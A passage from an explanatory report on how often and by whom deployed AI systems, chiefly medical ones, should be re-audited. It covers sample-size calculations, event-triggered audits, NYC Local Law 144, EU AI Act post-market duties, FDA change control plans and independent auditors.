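n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

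The constant 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Here the formula gives [(0.358 + 0.301) / 0.10]², or about 44 cases. A subgroup with four confirmed cases a month would take 11 months to reach that number.

| Sensitivity falls from 95% to | Cases needed | Wait at 4 cases a month | Wait at 40 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
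| 90% | 150 | 38 months | 4 months |
| 85% | 44 | 11 months | 5 weeks |
| 80% | 22 | 6 months | 2 to 3 weeks |

A quarterly audit that used only the latest three months would have 12 cases. To keep false alarms below 5%, auditors would have to set the alarm threshold at three misses. If sensitivity had fallen to 85%, three or more misses would occur only about one time in four. Most quarterly audits would therefore find "no significant change", whether or not the system had become less safe. The approximation is also slightly optimistic for small numbers, and an exact calculation gives 52 cases, or 13 months.

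Auditing a small subgroup more often helps little unless each audit combines the new cases with the earlier ones. Repeatedly testing the accumulated data raises the risk of a false alarm, so the alarm thresholds must account for the repeated tests. Feng and colleagues use a CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total of departures from the expected results and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

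Pooling cases across hospitals helps more. A system whose sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 85% will miss about four extra patients in 44 cases. If ten hospitals with the same fault each wait for 44 cases of their own, they will miss about 44 extra patients in total. By pooling their cases, they can detect the fall after about four extra misses, in little more than a month. Pooling can hide a fault that affects only one hospital, so each hospital still needs to monitor its own missing inputs and alarm rates.

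### Calendar and event triggers

If a sudden fault can begin at any time, the next annual audit will start six months later on average. An audit triggered by a change can start the same day. Useful triggers include a new model version, scanner or site, a revised diagnosis, a jump in missing values and a serious incident. Tesla's updates to its cameras and software after the crash in sun glare are a reason to repeat tests in glare and darkness.

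Event-triggered audits depend on somebody noticing the event. A manufacturer may update a scanner's software without telling the AI team, and a slow change in referrals has no single date that would prompt an audit. Scheduled audits catch some of what event triggers miss, so a high-risk system needs both.

Little direct evidence supports any particular audit interval. *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* mentions annual retraining or recalibration as a proposed strategy. In the six-year simulation reported in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model had an average AUC of 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months, and 0.892 with retraining every quarter. Most of the decline in the model without retraining came between 2020 and 2022, which suggests that a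 well-timed response mattered more than a shorter cycle. However, the study examined retraining, and audits might need a different schedule.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use hiring software to commission and publish an independent bias audit every year, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), found it "ineffective".

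The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits, according to a statement about the review reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). The review shows that a deadline achieves little if the regulator does not know who has to meet it, but it does not concern physical safety and cannot show whether a year is the right interval. Medical regulators have an advantage because they usually know which devices are on sale, though they may not know which hospitals use a particular version.

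### Duties after release in Europe and the United States

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for post-market monitoring. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Medical device makers can build this into the monitoring that device law already requires. Article 72 will apply from the same dates as Article 10 and, like Article 10, will not directly bind car makers.

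If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 of the Act requires its developers to reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

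The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union recognised in their July 2026 amendments to the Act that deployers can also cause biases. For example, a hospital might change a threshold or use a scan reader on children when the provider didn't intend it for them. Deployers must monitor high-risk systems according to the instructions and tell the provider about risks. But a missed tumour often looks like an ordinary late diagnosis, so relying on incident reports alone will miss many failures.

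In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and what risks they bring. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new submission. For example, a company could plan to retrain its scan-reading software for a new scanner, test it on patients whose data the company has not used before, and release the update only if sensitivity stays above a stated limit in every important subgroup.

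Such a plan amounts to a re-audit agreed in advance, and its value depends on the tests it contains. If the plan checks only overall AUC, a version that misses more patients from one group could pass. A plan that lets a company retrain on its device's own records could also build the feedback loop into the product. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* raised that objection to an early FDA proposal, calling it "potentially seriously flawed". Practical experience is limited so far, and Bilionis and colleagues note that few approved AI medical devices report any retraining after release.

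### Who should do the audit

Internal teams have the logs, know when a laboratory changed its methods and can stop an update the same day, so they are the only realistic choice for continuous monitoring. They can also measure more than error rates. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* describes how Colacci and other researchers compared a hospital system's predictions, the care that followed and patients' outcomes across social groups. The researchers found no differences between groups in deaths or transfers to intensive care.

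But a manufacturer's own team has a reason to choose an easy test or explain away a bad result. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that, in an outside evaluation, the widely used sepsis system that missed two-thirds of cases also had an AUC of only 0.63 and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. An independent auditor is most useful where the harm is severe and the people who run the system depend on its success.

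An independent auditor needs access to the underlying data. With only the manufacturer's summary, the auditor can check the arithmetic but not whether the labels are right or which patients are missing. Article 4a's limits on transferring and keeping sensitive data make full access harder in Europe. If the hospital keeps the records and runs the tests, the auditor can still choose the random sample, set the pass mark beforehand and see the results for every subgroup. The auditor should also be free to publish the results, because a company that pays for the audit could otherwise withhold a bad one.
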